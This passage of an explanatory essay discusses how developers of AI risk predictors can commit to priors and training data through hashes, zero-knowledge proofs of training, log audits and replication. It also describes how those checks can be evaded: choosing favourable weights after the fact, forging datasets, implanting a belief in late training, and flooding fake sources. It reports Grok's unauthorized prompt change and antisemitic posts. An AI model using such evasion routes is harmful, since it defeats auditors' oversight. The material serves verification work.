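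Earlier studies may be only partly relevant, so the draft allows companies to discount them. In one method, each earlier patient counts as a fixed fraction of a new one. The same method can be applied to the chemist's records of 200 similar compounds, two of which accumulated. At full weight, the records give an answer of 0.023 to the release question. If each record counts as a tenth, they amount to 20 compounds and 0.2 accumulations. With the same uniform prior as before, the chance of accumulation becomes 1.2/22, or 5.5%, and the answer is 0.059, which is above the company's limit. The developer should therefore fix the fraction in advance, because a developer who has seen both answers can choose the decision by choosing the fraction.

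A large enough drug trial can also outweigh a poor prior, and some of the methods in the draft automatically rely less on old studies when new patients' results conflict with them. The release question lacks this protection because no full-scale release has produced results that could conflict with odds of 1:99.

### What a predictor's developer would fix

For a predictor, the plan has to cover every choice that could move an answer on which the data are silent.

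| Choice | What the document should contain |
|---|---|
| Description language | The program that measures a theory's length, including its vocabulary |
| Hypothesis class | Rules for what counts as a hypothesis, and for when small and large releases share a mechanism |
| Prior weights | The formula, every exception to it, and everyone the developer consulted |
| Data selection | Sources, filters, cut-off date, and the rule for labelling a record as a measurement |
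| Omitted hypotheses | The reserve for the unknown, its likelihood, and the chance of harm it assumes |
| Revisions | Who can change the document, on what evidence, and from what date |

A public commitment only to give shorter theories more weight would be far too loose. Suppose a document leaves three yes-or-no choices open, which allows eight versions of the predictor. If each version independently had a 10% chance of putting the risk below the limit, the developer would have a 57% chance of finding at least one that did. Ten open choices would allow 1,024 versions and make finding one practically certain.

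The developer should finish the document before learning which questions will be sensitive, but a company that makes one compound already knows. A general rule for all chemicals, like a regulator's default, leaves less room for tailoring than a weight chosen for one product. An outside developer with many customers would be better placed than the manufacturer to write such a rule.

### Sealing the document with a hash

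A developer that doesn't want to publish its methods yet can still commit to them using a hash function, which turns a file into a short string of fixed length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that produce the same string.

1. The developer writes the document and adds a long random number to the file.
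2. It computes the hash and publishes it in a registry that records the date.
3. Customers ask their questions and get answers.
4. The developer releases the file, including the random number.
5. Anyone can hash the file and check that the result matches the published string.

*ZKBoost* (2026) writes the second step as c ← Com(m; r), where m is the document, r the random number and c the published string. Without r, a rival who knew everything in the document except the weight on accumulation, given to the nearest percent, could find it by hashing all 101 possible versions and seeing which one matched c.

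A match proves that the developer hasn't changed the file since committing to it, but not that it was the only file the developer committed to. A developer could commit to a hundred files with different weights and later open whichever was convenient. The registry would therefore have to allow only one current file per predictor and treat a refusal to open it as a breach.

### A tilt that predates the document

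If the developer writes down 1:99 because it wants the release to go ahead, the hash preserves that bias. One remedy is to let parties with opposed interests set the prior together. Suppose the company's chemist puts accumulation at 1% and an environmental group's toxicologist puts it at 50%. Averaging the two probabilities gives a prior of 25.5% and an answer of 0.237. Averaging the log odds gives a prior of 9.1% and an answer of 0.091.

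Either side might exaggerate once it knows the method. If the chemist says 0.01% instead of 1%, the first answer barely changes, to 0.233, but the second falls to 0.019 and the release goes ahead. Averaging the weights, however, lets either party block the release by giving accumulation a weight above about 9%. The parties would have to agree on a method before stating their numbers, and might well argue about the method instead.

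Drug trials offer only limited evidence that this works. In its draft guidance, FDA suggests using sceptical priors, which assign a low probability to a large drug effect, to guard against stopping a trial early for success. It suggests enthusiastic priors, which assign a large effect a higher probability, to guard against abandoning a trial too soon. FDA adds that sceptical priors haven't been standard practice in drug development.

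Another remedy is to publish the answer under several priors. FDA asks companies to do this and to plan the alternatives beforehand. Otherwise, a developer could report results only for accumulation weights of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. The conclusion would look robust because the answers, 0.014, 0.019 and 0.028, are all well below the limit. Reporting the answer under every possible weight would prevent this, but the range of answers is too wide to settle the decision by itself.

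### Whether the network follows the document

A developer could register equal weights and then train the network on something else. Cryptographers have proposed zero-knowledge proofs of training, which let a developer prove that a model came from a particular dataset and procedure without revealing the data or the model. *ZKBoost* defines one for models built from decision trees. An honest developer can always produce a valid proof, and anyone who produces one must know a dataset and a model that match. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to further training of language models. Its proof fails, except with negligible probability, if the developer uses a record that the rules exclude, skips an update or alters a setting.

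According to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), proving how a model was trained is substantially harder than proving how it produced one answer, because training is long, often random and orders of magnitude more complex. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) is designed for large language models, but it formally proves only that the committed weights achieve a claimed score on public test sequences. A predictor with odds of 1:99 and one with even odds could both pass this proof with the same score on records of small releases.

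Another approach, described in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), relies on logs. The developer saves its code, its batches of data in order, and periodic snapshots of the model. An inspector sees only hashes of these and picks some segments of the training run, which a computing centre that both sides trust then reruns. If a log has 1,000 segments and the inspector picks ten at random, the inspector has about a 65% chance of catching tampering in 100 of them, but only a 1% chance of catching tampering in one. A short final stage of training can be enough to implant a belief, so the inspector should always include the last segments.

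In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) add two checks. The developer commits in advance to the random seed used in training, which should make it harder to hide a backdoor in the random numbers. The inspector also tests whether the model fits data unusually well just after training on it, a brief effect that helps show whether a given record was really used. In their experiments, the checks caught a wide variety of attacks, including every known attack on an earlier type of training proof.

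These methods start from whatever data the developer commits to. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) explicitly leaves out attacks in which the provider chooses or forges the dataset, and says this is consistent with other work on proofs of training. A developer who removed every article about groundwater before training could therefore obtain a valid proof. To detect the removal, someone would have to compare the dataset with the original sources.

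Bengio and colleagues expect limited computing power to leave errors, so even a correct procedure can produce a network that departs from the declared prior. Auditors can test for this where the exact answer is easy to calculate. For example, if the document gives the two accounts equal weights, the network should answer 0.455, and an answer of 0.019 would contradict the document. Auditors can't run this test on a broad class of theories, because nobody can do the calculation over all of them.

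### Priors that nobody can write down

A guardrail adapted from a language model has no list of weights to register, so its developer can instead commit to the training data, the code, the random seed and the finished network. Publishing a hash of the network would help show that nobody swapped it after the sensitive question came up. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer first commits to the data and the model, and auditors can later request a calculation on either, with a proof that the developer did it correctly. An auditor could ask how many training documents mention accumulation in groundwater. The count would be informative, but it wouldn't measure how much weight the model gives to accumulation.

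An independent team could test both kinds of prior by building a predictor from the registered document or retraining the language model from the registered data. If the team got 0.455 where the original gave 0.019, something undeclared would probably have affected the original. Replication would not expose a tilt in the document or the data, because the second team would reproduce it. Nobody can try this with a Scientist AI yet, and retraining a large model is expensive.

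### What AI developers have disclosed

Companies have begun to publish some of the instructions they give their chatbots. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, started bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before a conversation. The company then began publishing the prompts online.

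In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. Readers of its published prompts could point to a recently added instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI removed the instruction, but later blamed outdated code elsewhere in the system. Publishing the prompts had helped outsiders notice a change quickly, but they could not check whether they were seeing all the instructions in use.

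That month users also found that a new version, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering questions on contested subjects, although its prompt didn't tell it to. Even a complete published prompt won't show tendencies that a model picked up in training, which could include a prior against accumulation.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a long document, which it calls a constitution, describing the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models. Anthropic also uses the document to train them. Readers can dispute what it says, but they can't use it to work out how probable Claude would consider accumulation, or to check how closely the training followed it.

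### Secrecy, misuse and outdated priors

Developers will object that a detailed registration gives away their methods. Publishing only a hash of it at first postpones the disclosure, but customers must then act on answers whose basis they can't yet read. In the meantime, a regulator could read the registration confidentially, though outside chemists couldn't challenge it.

Publication also helps attackers. If a document shows that the predictor starts with equal probabilities that a compound is safe or unsafe, and treats each independent website's assurance of safety as 1.2 times likelier if the compound is safe than if it is unsafe, an attacker could calculate that 17 apparently independent sites are enough to bring the predicted probability that it is unsafe below 5%. Keeping the estimates of source reliability confidential would make this harder, but it would also make it easier to hide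 a bias in them.

Developers may also keep a bad prior because they have promised not to change it. *When Things Don't Go According to Plan*, from the Association for Psychological Science, says that pre-registration was never meant to lock scientists irreversibly into a plan. Willroth and Atherton (2024) agree that researchers can have many legitimate reasons to depart from a plan, provided they report it. However, in *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 17% of those who had preregistered a study said they had lost credibility after deviating from a plan. A developer who expects to lose credibility by reporting a change has a reason to hide it, even if it is an honest correction.

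A revision rule can reduce the problem. New measurements can enter as data immediately, without changing the prior. When the developer wants to change the prior, it can publish the reason, apply the change to every compound it affects, and report the old and new answers side by side for any pending question. If a laboratory discovers a mechanism of accumulation that the hypothesis class had left out, waiting for a review could be dangerous, so the rule could require review in advance only for changes that lower the estimated risk.
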